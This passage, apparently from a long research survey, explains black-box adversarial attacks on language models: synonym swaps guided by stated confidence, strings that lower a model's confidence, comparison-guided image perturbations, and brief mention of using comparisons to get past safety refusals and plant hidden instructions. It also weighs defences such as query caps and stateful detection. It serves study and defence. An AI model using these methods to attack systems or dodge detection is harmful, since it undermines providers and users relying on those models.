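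Carlini's group also considered adding noise to the scores. They wrote that enough noise would prevent the attack but make the scores less useful. In their experiments, they added the same noise every time a prompt was repeated, so an attacker couldn't remove it by averaging repeated answers. The energy filter in Intel's processors and the noise defences for image classifiers add new noise for each reading or query, which is easier to average away.

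Their test of rounding was less direct. They stored the weights of an open model, Llama-7B, with 8 or 4 bits each instead of 16, and the attack found the same hidden size with the same number of queries. This is expected because rounding the weights does not change the hidden size, and the model's scores still follow the same kind of pattern. The test does not show what would happen if a provider rounded the log-probabilities it returns.

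A provider could cap logit-bias queries for each prompt so that nobody could collect as many scores as the model's hidden size. With five scores per query and a hidden size of 2,048, the cap would be 409 queries. But the provider couldn't base the cap on the real hidden size, because anyone who discovered the cap could then calculate the size. It would also have to keep a shared record of every customer's queries, since one person can open many accounts, and that record would be a privacy risk. The group was no more hopeful about stateful detection, which attackers had often evaded in other settings.

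Carlini's group doubted that providers could hide these scores completely in the long run, because customers want them and other settings may reveal them indirectly. Some interfaces apparently still returned token probabilities in 2026, since ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote that interfaces "often" restrict them.

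## Stated confidence as a guide for changing a classifier's answer

Even when a provider hides every score, an attacker can still see the confidence that a model states in its text. Formento and colleagues tested whether this is enough to guide a search like the one in the leaflet example. Their attacker, who sees only what the model writes, replaces words in a text with synonyms until the model misclassifies the text.

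A single stated confidence value would be a poor guide, because models tend to state a few round numbers and most single-word changes would not change the number. Formento and colleagues addressed this by asking the model for many guesses at once.

### A fine score from a five-word scale

The model first gave up to 20 guesses at the class of one text. In a second exchange, it rated its confidence in each guess with one of five words, from "highest" to "lowest". Formento and colleagues gave higher-rated guesses more weight, added up the weights for each class, and used each class's share of the total as that class's score.

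A single rating has only five possible values, but a score based on 20 rated guesses can have hundreds. If a new synonym turns one guess from "positive" to "negative", or lowers one rating from "high" to "medium", the score changes slightly. Scripts on web pages have similarly measured short times with a coarse clock by combining many readings. Those readings came from separate runs, but the 20 guesses come in one reply, so each can depend on the ones before it.

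In one example, the text was a sentence from a favourable film review, and the search carried on after the model's answer had changed:

| Words changed | Model's answer | Score for "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Positive | 0.13 |
| 1 | Positive | 0.33 |
| 2 | Negative | 0.78 |
| 3 | Negative | 0.94 |
| 4 | Negative | 0.97 |
| 5 | Negative | 0.97 |

An attacker who could see only the label would have thought the first change was useless. The third change put in a more enthusiastic word, but the score for "negative" still rose, so the score depended little on the review's meaning.

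The second change also left a phrase that no English speaker would write. Formento and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer changed and an automatic score of similarity between the old and new text was at least 0.84. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the words of a text. In successful attacks on one model, the average perplexity of the film reviews rose from 70 to 111, so readers might well notice something odd about the altered reviews.

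### How much the signal helped

The main tests used two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and 500 texts from each of three datasets. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, AG-News contains news items to sort by topic, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. The attacker could change at most five words in a text. The table gives attack success rates among the texts that the model had classified correctly, along with the two measures of how good its stated confidence was:

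| Model and dataset | Guided by stated confidence | Best label-only attack | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, SST-2 | 19.73% | 9.73% | 0.13 | 0.97 |
| LLaMA, AG-News | 30.74% | 26.71% | 0.14 | 0.93 |
| LLaMA, StrategyQA | 45.67% | 29.67% | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| Mistral, SST-2 | 17.94% | 16.08% | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Mistral, AG-News | 38.33% | 26.43% | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Mistral, StrategyQA | 39.26% | 30.99% | 0.13 | 0.64 |

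Stated confidence helped in all six tests, by 2 to 16 percentage points. Having the model rewrite the text with no signal to guide it worked less than 4% of the time.

The attack did best on StrategyQA, where the AUROC was weakest. Both models answered only about 60% of these yes-or-no questions correctly, and guessing would get about half of them right. Many of their answers were therefore probably close to a coin toss, and a small change can flip such an answer. The label-only attacks also had their highest success rates on StrategyQA. AUROC is also only a rough measure of how well stated confidence can guide a search.

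The savings in queries are harder to judge. On SST-2 with LLaMA, successful attacks guided by confidence took 25.6 queries on average, against 82.95 for SSPAttack, the better of the two label-only methods in that test. Counting failed attempts too, the attack guided by confidence averaged 21.81 queries and SSPAttack 11.11. SSPAttack begins by changing many words at once, and it seems to stop early if that doesn't change the answer. The two averages imply that its failures took only three or four queries each, compared with about 21 for the attack guided by confidence.

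Failed attempts also use queries, so the average number of queries per success is the queries per attempt divided by the success rate. This comes to about 111 with stated confidence and 114 without it. With Mistral on the same dataset, the guided attack took more queries per success, about 130 compared with 94. So on film reviews, stated confidence let the attacker change the classifier's answer on more texts, but didn't clearly reduce the number of queries per success.

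### One number, random answers and a larger model

Formento and colleagues also tried the simple version, in which the model gives one guess and one confidence score between 0 and 1. On SST-2 with LLaMA, the attack's success rate fell from 19.73% to 16.67%, still well above the best label-only attack. On StrategyQA it fell from 45.67% to 25.85%, slightly below the best label-only attack. They thought this was probably because a single number gives a less fine-grained signal. A coarse signal can therefore weaken this attack considerably, as long as the attacker can't ask for more guesses.

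The main tests used a temperature close to zero. Temperature controls the randomness of a model's word choices, and near zero the same text should get the same score every time. At a temperature of 0.7, the attack's success rate was higher in all six tests, rising from 19.73% to 35.79% on SST-2 with LLaMA and from 38.33% to 78.44% on AG-News with Mistral. One might have expected the added randomness to hide small changes in confidence, much as noise hides a small signal in a power trace.

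Some of the extra successes may be luck, because a model that chooses its words partly at random will sometimes change its answer to an unaltered text. Luck can't easily explain all of them, since SSPAttack did worse at the higher temperature in four of the six tests. This randomness is also quite different from the noise defences that providers have tried on scores, because it affected the model's answer as well as its confidence. A provider who adds noise would normally leave the answer unchanged.

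GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, was harder to fool:

| Dataset | SSPAttack (label-only) | Guided by stated confidence | Larger guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 5.32% | 14.58% | 28.42% |
| AG-News | 1.14% | 9.2% | 14.77% |
| StrategyQA | 20.0% | 29.69% | 36.76% |

The percentages are consistent with about 100 texts per test, so SSPAttack's 1.14% on AG-News would be a single text. The larger search tried more synonyms and, on two of the datasets, more words. It also began with the words whose removal changed the stated confidence most. On AG-News, it averaged 412 queries per success.

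GPT-4o's stated confidence was at least as informative as that of the small models, with an AUROC of 0.97 on SST-2 and 0.74 on StrategyQA. Formento and colleagues expect larger models to get better at stating their confidence, which would make the attack more powerful. But GPT-4o was both better than LLaMA at stating its confidence and harder to attack. A more informative confidence score may not help an attacker much if synonym swaps cause the classifier to make fewer mistakes.

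### Asking in several wordings

Stated confidence also depends on how the question is worded. In *Exploiting Prompt-induced Confidence for Black-Box Attacks on LLMs*, Chen, Tang and Chen (2025) began the request with one of three openings, each encouraging the model to think carefully. One opening lowered LLaMA's ECE on SST-2 from 0.126 to 0.073, but it also lowered Mistral's AUROC on StrategyQA from 0.64 to 0.54, close to chance. Mistral's AUROC fell in eight of nine comparisons, although Chen, Tang and Chen describe the openings as consistently improving calibration.

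Their attack adds up the confidence that the model states under the different wordings, and looks for word changes that lower the total. The success rates were much higher than those of the earlier attack:

| Dataset | LLaMA, Formento and colleagues | LLaMA, Chen and colleagues | Mistral, Formento and colleagues | Mistral, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 19.7% | 33.9% | 17.9% | 30.2% |
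| AG-News | 30.7% | 36.0% | 38.3% | 54.2% |
| StrategyQA | 45.7% | 77.0% | 39.3% | 75.7% |

It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from the wordings. Chen and colleagues also added a second way of changing the text, using a language model to fill in replacement words, and they didn't test the two additions separately. More choices of changes can make a large difference by themselves. In a smaller test by Formento and colleagues, raising the number of synonyms per word from 10 to 50 increased the success rate on SST-2 from 20.0% to 32.6%, with no change to the wording. It also increased the queries per success from 29 to 79.

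Chen and colleagues say that their attack uses fewer queries than its rivals, but their tables don't include query counts. Asking in three wordings should take more queries per change than asking in one. The attack's success rate also varied by model. On StrategyQA, it was 77.0% against LLaMA, but only 23.2% against Qwen2.5-7B and 12.4% against Gemma2-9B.

### Lowering the confidence itself

These attacks use stated confidence only to change the answer. Obadinma and Zhu (2025) attacked the confidence itself in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*. In their example, a lawyer uses a language model to search old cases and reads only those that the model marks as relevant with high confidence. Someone who can tamper with the database could alter the cases so that the model's confidence drops below the lawyer's threshold, and the lawyer would never see them.

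The attacker is usually someone other than the user, since a user who wants a lower confidence score can ask for one. When Obadinma and Zhu added a request for a low score to plain questions, GPT-3.5's average confidence fell by 62.5 points, to 32%.

Their main tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 on medical exam questions, StrategyQA, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They took 200 questions from each set. They asked for confidence in four ways: directly, after step-by-step reasoning, separately for each step, and as an average over three samples. The attacks made small edits to the question and kept an edit only if the stated confidence fell. Here are the averages for two of the four kinds of edit:

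| | Synonyms | Random word swaps, removals and synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in confidence, all questions | 5.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Questions on which confidence fell | 29.3% | 42.5% |
| Average fall on those questions | 18.5 points | 17.6 points |
| Originally right answers that changed | 22.2% | 42.0% |
| Originally wrong answers that changed | 34.9% | 74.0% |

On most questions, the stated confidence didn't fall. Where it did, it fell far enough to matter to someone who relies on a confidence threshold, for example from 90% to about 72%. The attack stopped as soon as the answer changed, so a longer search might have lowered the confidence further. Some of the new answers may have been reasonable, since removing a word can change a question's meaning.

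Obadinma and Zhu report that their attacks changed up to 100% of the answers that were originally right, but one of the tests that reached 100% seems to have had only seven such answers. That test used 200 TruthfulQA questions and Llama-3-8B with step-by-step reasoning. The other attacks in it changed 14.3%, 28.6% and 85.7% of the right answers, which are one, two and six sevenths, and the percentages for the wrong answers fit a total of 193.

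Seven right answers is far fewer than guessing among four options would give. When Obadinma and Zhu asked the same model directly, the percentages are consistent with 126 right answers out of 200. The researchers' software recorded "none of the above" when it could not read an answer, which perhaps happened often with the step-by-step replies. The averages in the table include this test, so the rates for GPT-4o are a better guide to how easily a capable model's answers can be changed. For GPT-4o, random word edits changed 25% of the originally right answers and lowered the average confidence by roughly 6 points.

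Stated confidence also changed little in two other tests. Obadinma and Zhu removed the words of each question one after another, starting with the most important. Answers changed more and more often, but average confidence stayed within 15 points of its starting value, even when most of the question was gone. They also tested film reviews that other researchers had altered only to cause wrong answers. These reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy from 100% to about 86%, but its confidence by less than 5 points.

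Stated confidence can evidently guide a search even though it barely changes when the question is missing, since keeping only the edits that lowered it changed many answers. But the attacker has to try many edits that leave it unchanged. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, had the model compare two inputs instead.

Obadinma and Zhu also searched for a fixed string of words that would lower a model's confidence on any question when added to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model. The best strings lowered Llama-3-8B's average confidence by 10.3 points, and by 29.5 in one test, while random words about uncertainty lowered it by only 0.3. The strings lowered GPT-3.5's confidence by only 1.6 points, but a version written in ordinary sentences lowered it by 6.7 points and Llama's by 3.4.

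### The defences that researchers tried

Obadinma and Zhu tested four defences against the strings written in ordinary sentences. Two of them change the prompt before the model answers it. The first paraphrases the prompt to try to remove the harmful wording. The second, SmoothLLM, makes several randomly altered copies and combines the model's answers to them.

They measured how far each defence moved Llama-3-8B's average confidence, both with and without the string in the prompt. The gap between the two shows how much of the string's effect was left. Averaged over three datasets and three ways of asking, their figures work out as follows:

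| Defence | Fall in confidence caused by the string | Untampered questions on which confidence changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 points | not applicable |
| Paraphrasing | 8.7 points | 58% |
| SmoothLLM | 1.9 points | 89% |

Paraphrasing, used as a defence, made the attack more effective. The largest effect was on direct medical questions, where the string lowered confidence by 34 points after paraphrasing. Without any defence, it lowered confidence on direct questions by at most 13.6 points on any of the three datasets.

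Obadinma and Zhu judged both defences largely ineffective. That seems a little harsh for SmoothLLM, which roughly halved the effect of the string. But it also changed the stated confidence on nearly nine in ten untampered questions, by an average of 14 points for direct StrategyQA questions. Few people who rely on stated confidence would accept such changes to remove a 2-point error.

The other two defences are meant to detect and block tampered prompts. One measures perplexity, or how hard text is to predict, which is high for a string of unrelated words. The other is a general-purpose filter called LLM-Guard. In most cases, both let through the majority of the prompts on which the string had lowered confidence. The strings were ordinary sentences, so they were hard to detect by perplexity.

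All four defences act on the prompt, not on the stated number. The closest test of rounding replaced percentages with seven phrases, ranging from "completely certain" to "very uncertain". On TruthfulQA, the four kinds of edit then lowered confidence by an average of 6.2 points for Llama-3-8B and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, compared with about 5.8 and 3.9 points when the models gave percentages. The coarser scale gave no protection, and individual falls were often larger because any drop had to be at least one whole step. Asking for the confidence in a separate exchange, without telling the model that the answer was its own, also brought little benefit.

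Formento and colleagues discuss defences but did not test any. They doubt that providers will want to stop models from stating their confidence, add noise to it, or make it deliberately inaccurate, because many researchers are working to make stated confidence a standard feature. For later work, they suggest training models on the altered texts and watching for users whose queries look like a search.

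Even if a model were banned from stating its confidence, an attacker could still estimate it. Formento and colleagues asked a model the same question 20 times at a high temperature and counted how often it gave each answer. On SST-2 with LaMA, this separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.97. They thought this method impractical for an attack because every word change would take 20 queries.

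## Asking which of two inputs is closer

Most of the small edits that Obadinma and Zhu tried didn't lower the model's stated confidence. When the number stays the same after an edit, an attacker can't tell whether the model became slightly less sure. In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the model both versions of an input and asking which was closer to what they wanted. The useful part of the answer is a single yes or no.

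### Comparing two photographs

Their main tests used vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. They started with 57 photographs that every model recognised correctly, and tried to alter each one until the model no longer recognised the object in it. They could make up to 1,000 queries and change each colour value by at most 32, on a scale from 0 to 255.

The search works much like the editor's in the leaflet example. The attacker makes a random change to the photograph, shows the model the old and new versions, and keeps the new one if the model picks it as less likely to contain the object. She then checks the result by asking the model directly whether the object is there. The changes could be easy to see. In one example, the model's response described a purple square covering the middle of the fish. The model picked the new version in four of the first six comparisons,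 and eventually identified the fish as part of a human body.

Zhang and colleagues asked for ratings out of 100, but these didn't work for this search because the answers took only about three values, 0, 5 and 95. Suppose a model's internal estimate that a photograph shows a fish falls from 96% to 94% after a change. The model would probably output 95 both times, and the attacker would discard a useful change. With a comparison, the attacker asks only which estimate is lower.

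A rating can carry more information than a comparison. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, while a rating would carry 6.66 bits if a model used all 101 values from 0 to 100 equally often. Dai and Wang measured between 0.95 and 1.88 bits per rating in their six models, but those ratings were for different questions. Two nearly identical photographs will usually get the same rating, so the second rating adds almost nothing, whereas a comparison is entirely about the difference between them.

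Formento and colleagues got a usable signal from a five-word scale, but they combined up to 20 rated guesses into each score. Their task also differed, because replacing a word in a short film review can change the review's meaning. A coarse scale is less of a problem when the inputs differ that much.

Separate evidence suggests that models are better at comparing than at rating. In *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025) wanted to help honest users spot mistakes. They showed a model two questions with its own answers and asked which answer it was more confident about. They then converted the results of many such comparisons into a score for each question, using the rating systems that rank chess players. They tested five models on 14 sets of questions and measured how accurate each model was when it could skip the questions it was least sure of. On this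 measure, the scores from comparisons beat direct ratings by 3.5% on average.

That is a modest gain, and it took many comparisons per question. The photographs were a harder case for ratings because the two versions differed so little.

### Are better models easier to attack?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable models are more vulnerable because they are better at judging which input is closer to the goal. Here are the attack success rates for all ten models. The third column is for a search guided by log-probabilities, where the service returned them. The last two columns are for photographs that the researchers first altered to fool other models whose internals they could see. Such photographs often fool unfamiliar models too, and are also a good starting point for a search.

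| Model | Comparisons | Log-probabilities | Photographs made on other models | The same, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.3% | 93.0% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.0% | 96.5% | 68.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.4% | 82.5% | 75.5% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 26.3% | 45.6% | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 28.1% | 10.5% | 63.2% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 87.7% | 92.9% | 94.7% |
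| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | not available | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6% | not available | 35.1% | 59.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0% | not available | 49.1% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | not available | 31.6% | 64.9% |

The claim holds for the three Qwen models, whose names give their size in billions of parameters. The results for the two Llama models differ by one photograph. The claim fails for Anthropic's models, since the attack worked on 26 photographs with Claude Haiku 3.5 but only 15 with the much more capable Claude Opus 4. The attack also worked more often on GPT-4o mini than on the newer GPT-5 mini, though with 57 photographs that gap could be partly luck.

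The log-probability column helps to explain the mixed results. The smallest Qwen model was very easy to fool when the attacker could see log-probabilities, so its 5.3% reflects poor comparisons rather than more reliable object recognition. In both the Qwen and Llama families, the largest model was the hardest to fool with log-probabilities. A more capable model therefore seems to give the attacker better directions while making fewer mistakes that she can exploit, and either effect can be larger. GPT-4o's results in Formento and colleagues' tests are consistent with this.

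Comparisons were also a much weaker guide than log-probabilities on five of the six models where the researchers could try both, the exception being the larger Llama model. On nine of the ten models, photographs made on other models worked better than a search by comparisons alone. Comparisons were most useful as a second step. They raised the success rate from 31.6% to 64.9% on Claude Opus 4, where the service returned no log-probabilities.

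In a harder test, an attack succeeded only if the model mistook the object in a photograph for a particular wrong one. Comparisons failed completely on the Qwen and Llama models, which couldn't tell which of two photographs looked more like one object and less like another. On GPT-5 mini, comparisons raised the success rate from 70.1% to 79.0%. Zhang and colleagues report that comparisons also helped them get past models' safety refusals and make models follow instructions hidden in a document.

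All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may be a poor guide to current ones.

### What happens when the model picks wrongly

The models sometimes preferred the worse version, but this needn't stop a search. Suppose an attacker tries 100 random changes, of which 50 help and 50 do equal harm, and keeps those the model prefers. If the model is always right, she keeps only the 50 good changes. If it is right 70% of the time, she keeps 35 good changes and 15 bad ones, a net gain of 20. If it is right half the time, she keeps 25 of each and makes no progress.

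El Bakkali El Kadi, Bouftini and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization*, analysed a search of this kind, which tries a random change and keeps or rejects it after one unreliable comparison. If each comparison is right with a probability of at least ½ + *p*, the number of comparisons they need for a given result is proportional to 1/*p*². The cost of wrong answers then works out as follows:

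| Share of comparisons that are right | Good changes kept minus bad ones, per 100 tried | Comparisons needed, relative to perfect answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 1 |
| 80% | 30 | 2.8 |
| 70% | 20 | 6.25 |
| 60% | 10 | 25 |
| 55% | 5 | 100 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

The last column grows faster than the middle one shrinks because an unreliable model slows the search in two ways. Each change gains less on average, and because the risk of overshooting stays the same, the search also has to take smaller steps. Noise in power traces has a similar effect, since the number of traces an attack needs grows as the square of the noise.

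The attacker can also make only a limited number of comparisons. A search that needs 200 comparisons when all are correct needs 1,250 when 70% are correct, which is more than Zhang and colleagues allowed. This may partly explain why log-probabilities did so much better.

The analysis fails if the answers don't depend on the inputs. The smallest Qwen model always picked the first photograph, even when the researchers swapped the two. Weak models still did something similar a year later. *VisionQ* (2026) tested models as judges of pictures produced by computer-vision software. When the researchers rearranged the pictures, a model that hadn't been trained for judging picked the same picture again on only 37% of questions, compared with 58% for a version that had.

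A model's preferences can also be circular. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had language models compare three written answers to the same instruction, two at a time. GPT-4 Turbo sometimes preferred A to B and B to C, but C to A. This happened in about 4% of cases when the answers came from models of clearly different quality, and in 8% when all three were of similar quality. GPT-3.5 Turbo's preferences were circular in 21% to 23% of cases. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a circle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5 Turbo was barely more consistent than chance.

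During a search, the attacker could accept three changes in a row that each seemed to bring her closer, yet end up no closer than when she started. She also compares versions that are very similar, and GPT-4 Turbo was least consistent on comparisons of that kind.

### Finding a minimum without seeing any values

Mathematicians had studied searches guided by comparisons long before anyone tried them on language models. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) gives the example of fitting glasses. A patient can't put a number on how blurred the letters look, but can say whether the next lens makes them look better or worse.

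Suppose someone is adjusting a dial from 0 to 16, and the best setting is 11.3. She doesn't know this, but she can compare any two settings, and the quality gets steadily worse on either side of the best one. She starts in the middle, at 8:

| Comparison | Better setting | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 4 | 8 | The best setting is above 4 |
| 8 and 12 | 12 | The best setting is above 8 |
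| 12 and 10 | 12 | The best setting is above 10 |
| 12 and 14 | 12 | The best setting is below 14 |

Her first two comparisons narrow the range from 16 units to 8, and the next two narrow it to the 4 units between 10 and 14. Every two comparisons halve the range, so twenty reduce it about a thousandfold, and she never needs to know how good any setting is.

Jamieson and colleagues extended this to problems with many dials. Their method picks one at random, searches along it as above, then picks another. To cope with wrong answers, it repeats each comparison until it is confident which setting is better. They assumed that the answer for two settings *x* and *y* is right with a probability of at least

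$$\frac12 + \min\left\{\delta_0,\ \mu\,|f(x)-f(y)|^{\kappa-1}\right\}$$

where *f* is the quantity to minimise, such as the blur. The constants δ₀ and μ describe how reliable the answers are, and κ describes what happens near a tie. If κ is 1, a close comparison is as reliable as any other. If κ is 2, answers become less reliable in proportion as the two settings become more alike, which is what happens when someone compares two scores that each contain ordinary random noise.

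For κ = 2, they proved that no method can guarantee an average error much below √(*n*/*T*) after *T* comparisons, where *n* is the number of dials and the error is how far the final value of *f* is above its lowest possible value. The formulas here leave out constants. With noisy scores instead of comparisons, the best possible error falls at the same rate as *T* grows, so halving the error takes about four times as many queries in both cases. Their method has an error of roughly *n*√(*n*/*T*), which also falls at that rate but could be *n* times as large as the best possible error.

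This theorem assumes that *f* is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point, no flat stretches and no sudden changes in slope. A model's confidence that a photograph shows a fish probably doesn't have this shape. The guarantee also requires that the search can try any input, while an attacker on images can change each colour value only a little. Jamieson and colleagues left searches with such limits as an open problem.

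Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. Richtárik and Mahran (2026), in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle*, considered bowls that may have flat stretches and showed that error-free comparisons need only slightly more queries than exact values do. This was unexpected because the fastest known methods use the steepness of the bowl, which comparisons can't reveal. Doubling every value of *f* makes the bowl twice as steep but doesn't change which of two points is lower. Their method uses only the direction of the slope. If each answer is right with a fixed probability above one half, taking a majority vote over repeated answers keeps the method nearly as fast.

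The vote assumes that repeating the question gives the model another chance to be right, but a language model that always gives the same answer to the same question will repeat its mistakes. The simple search that El Bakkali El Kadi's group analysed doesn't depend on repeats, because it tries a new random change after every answer.

El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues also did not assume a bowl shape, so their setting is the closest to the attack on photographs. But they guarantee only that the search comes close to a level spot, where small changes make little difference, and that spot may not be low enough to fool the model. If answers also become unreliable near a tie, finding a spot that is twice as level takes up to 16 times as many comparisons, rather than four times.

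All these results describe the worst case, and an attack may do much better. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, each a dial. At 1,000 queries, *T* is far smaller than *n*, so the 2012 theorem gives no guarantee. El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues partly explain how a search can still succeed. If *f* depends on only a few combinations of the dials, the number of comparisons depends on the number of those combinations, not on the total number of dials. An attacker also doesn't need to find the lowest point, since she can stop as soon as the model gives the wrong answer.

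A language model may not use a fixed score when it compares two inputs. Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, show that a search can work without one. They assume only that some inputs are preferred to others and look for the most preferred, though Richtárik and Mahran note that the results still require the preferences to have a fairly regular shape.

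The theory therefore suggests that hiding scores offers limited protection if a model answers comparisons reliably. It doesn't predict how reliable a particular model will be, and reliability varied a great deal in the photograph tests.

### Models that decline to compare

A model can also refuse to compare the inputs. In the tests that involved safety refusals, GPT-4o mini refused every comparison, which left the attacker with no signal. Zhang and colleagues list this among the ways their method fails, along with models too weak to make the comparison and wrong answers from capable models.

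The researchers suggest turning such refusals into a defence by training models not to give feedback that could guide a step-by-step attack. They also suggest that providers could restrict statements of confidence on security-sensitive questions. They didn't test either idea, and they warn that both could interfere with legitimate uses.

Their results suggest that refusals would protect some uses much better than others. GPT-4o mini refused every comparison in the safety tests, but on photographs, attacks using comparisons succeeded against it more often than against any other model tested. A request to compare two pictures of a fish looks harmless, so a model has little reason to refuse it.

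Refusing all comparisons would prevent people from using language models as judges, which many now do. Xu and colleagues based their tests on AlpacaEval, a public ranking of language models in which another model compares their answers in pairs. Refusing comparisons would also disable the method that Shrivastava and colleagues developed to warn users about doubtful answers.

An honest user may ask for one comparison, or for many comparisons of different things. The attack on photographs needs hundreds of comparisons of almost the same picture, and the last defence Zhang and colleagues suggest is to look for such a series.

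## Limits on the number of queries, and detection of a series

A bank card counts wrong PINs and blocks itself, usually after three in a row, so it doesn't have to detect a series of guesses. The door lock described at the start had no counter, so an attacker could time each digit as often as she liked. With only three guesses, she couldn't average out the noise for even one digit, and her chance of hitting a four-digit code by luck would be 3 in 10,000.

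Some early cards that limited PIN guesses checked the PIN before counting the attempt. A thief who measured the card's current could see that a guess was wrong and cut the power before the card counted it, which gave her unlimited guesses. Designers now make the card count the attempt first and reset the count if the PIN is right.

A PIN retry counter works because the card can distinguish a wrong PIN from a right one, and owners seldom enter theirs wrong three times in a row. Encryption has no wrong attempts to count, because an attacker who records power traces has the chip encrypt as it normally would. The designer can only limit how often the chip uses the same key.

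### Fewer traces for each key

Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 traces to recover a key byte, roughly the number that Das and colleagues needed for their unprotected AES circuit, but the chip retires each key after 50 encryptions. If the right guess stands out by four standard errors with 1,000 traces, it stands out by only 4 × √(50/1000), or about 0.9, with 50. Dozens of the 255 wrong guesses will show a larger difference by chance.

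A chip can replace a retired key by re-keying, which means deriving a fresh key for each session, for example by hashing the old key or by combining a master key with a counter. Many bank cards do this for every payment. An attacker can still record 50 traces in each of 20 sessions, but she can't pool all 1,000 because the correct guess for a key byte is different in each session, so she has only 50 traces for each key. Kocher, Jaffe and Jun recommended both key-use counters and hashing the key between transactions in their 1999 paper.

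Re-keying doesn't protect every key. If the chip derives every session key from one master key, it uses that master key repeatedly, so the designer has to protect the derivation by other means. Browsers and web servers agree on new session keys for each connection, but the server uses the same long-term RSA key with every visitor, and Brumley and Boneh recovered that key. A busy server can't replace its RSA key after a few hundred connections, so it needs blinding. No practical cap helps a chip like the Cortex-M0 that Bronchain and Standaert attacked, because they recovered its key from fewer than ten traces.

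Testers need to know how many traces a device should withstand. The 2016 edition of ISO/IEC 17825, an international standard for testing cryptographic devices against side-channel attacks, required them to look for leaks in 10,000 traces for security level 3 and 100,000 for level 4, the highest. At Tattikota and Immler's recording speed, collecting those traces would take about three minutes for level 3 and 28 minutes for level 4. Their attack used about 1.1 million traces, so passing the test at 100,000 wouldn't rule out a similar attack.

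### How low a cap on queries would have to be

Providers of language models also limit queries, mostly to control costs and share out capacity. Whether a rate limit gets in an attacker's way depends on how many queries she needs:

| Attack | Result | Measurements or queries |
|---|---|---|
| Timing an RSA web server | One key | 1,433,600 |
| Power traces from the RP2350 | One key | About 1.1 million |
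| Power traces from an unprotected AES circuit | One byte of a key | About 1,000 |
| Power traces from masked AES on a Cortex-M0, after profiling | One key | Fewer than 10 |
| Stated confidence, film reviews, LLaMA-3-8B | One altered review | About 111, counting failed attempts |
| Comparing two inputs | One altered input | 5 to 450 on average |

The last row comes from Zhang and colleagues, and its range covers several kinds of attack. The lowest averages come from their tests of safety refusals, where some attempts needed little or no searching. Against GPT-4 Turbo, for instance, 54% succeeded before the search began. The photograph searches stopped at 1,000 queries, so their averages leave out any success that would have taken more. A stolen key is also more valuable to an attacker than an altered photograph, because it opens everything it protects until the owner replaces it, whereas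 the attacker has to start again for each new photograph.

Even so, the numbers are close to what ordinary people use. Khilar (2026) studied real chatbot conversations in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* and gave simulated attackers the same volume of queries as typical users, about 33 per account per week, excluding people who sent fewer than ten. A cap of 100 a week, about three times that average, would stretch a 450-query search on one account to five weeks. Five accounts could finish it in one week, and a search that needs five queries would never reach the cap. The cap would also stop heavy users, such as a programmer who sends 100 requests in a day.

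In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an attack can succeed with only one bit of information per query, and concluded that defenders need to monitor across queries as well as check each one. If counting queries doesn't separate attackers from customers, the provider can look at how similar the queries are.

### Near-copies of one picture

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a way to detect a series of attack queries to an image classifier. The system kept a record of each account's pictures. A neural network reduced every picture to 256 numbers, chosen so that similar-looking pictures got similar numbers. When a new picture arrived, the system found the 50 most similar ones in the account's record and calculated their average distance from it. If that distance fell below a threshold, the service would close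 the account. The researchers set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of the classifier's training pictures if they were submitted as queries.

They then ran two label-only attacks without stopping them, and counted the detections:

| Attack | Average queries | Detections |
|---|---|---|
| Following the boundary between two labels | 14,720 | 288 |
| Estimating the gradient | 325,200 | 6,377 |

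Both come to one detection for every 51 queries. The system could hardly have detected attacks more often, because it needed 50 earlier pictures for comparison and cleared its record after each detection. An attacker would have had to open 288 accounts to alter one picture. Whether that would deter her depends on what an account costs. Chen, Carlini and Wagner assumed that providers would require something like a credit card or phone number.

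In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) assumed that attackers could get as many accounts as they liked. Their system therefore compared each picture with recent pictures from all accounts, and rejected near-duplicates instead of closing the account. To do this quickly, it gave each picture a fingerprint. It first rounded the colour values, which removed most of the small differences between an attacker's queries. It then turned many short stretches of pixels into hashes, which are codes that nobody can feasibly turn back into the original. Two nearly identical pictures share most of their hashes, so the system only had to count matches.

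Attacks at the time typically took thousands of queries, and Blacklight detected most of them within two to six. Attackers who continued after the first detection never succeeded against Blacklight, while 78% to 100% of them succeeded against the 2019 system.

### Attackers who adapt

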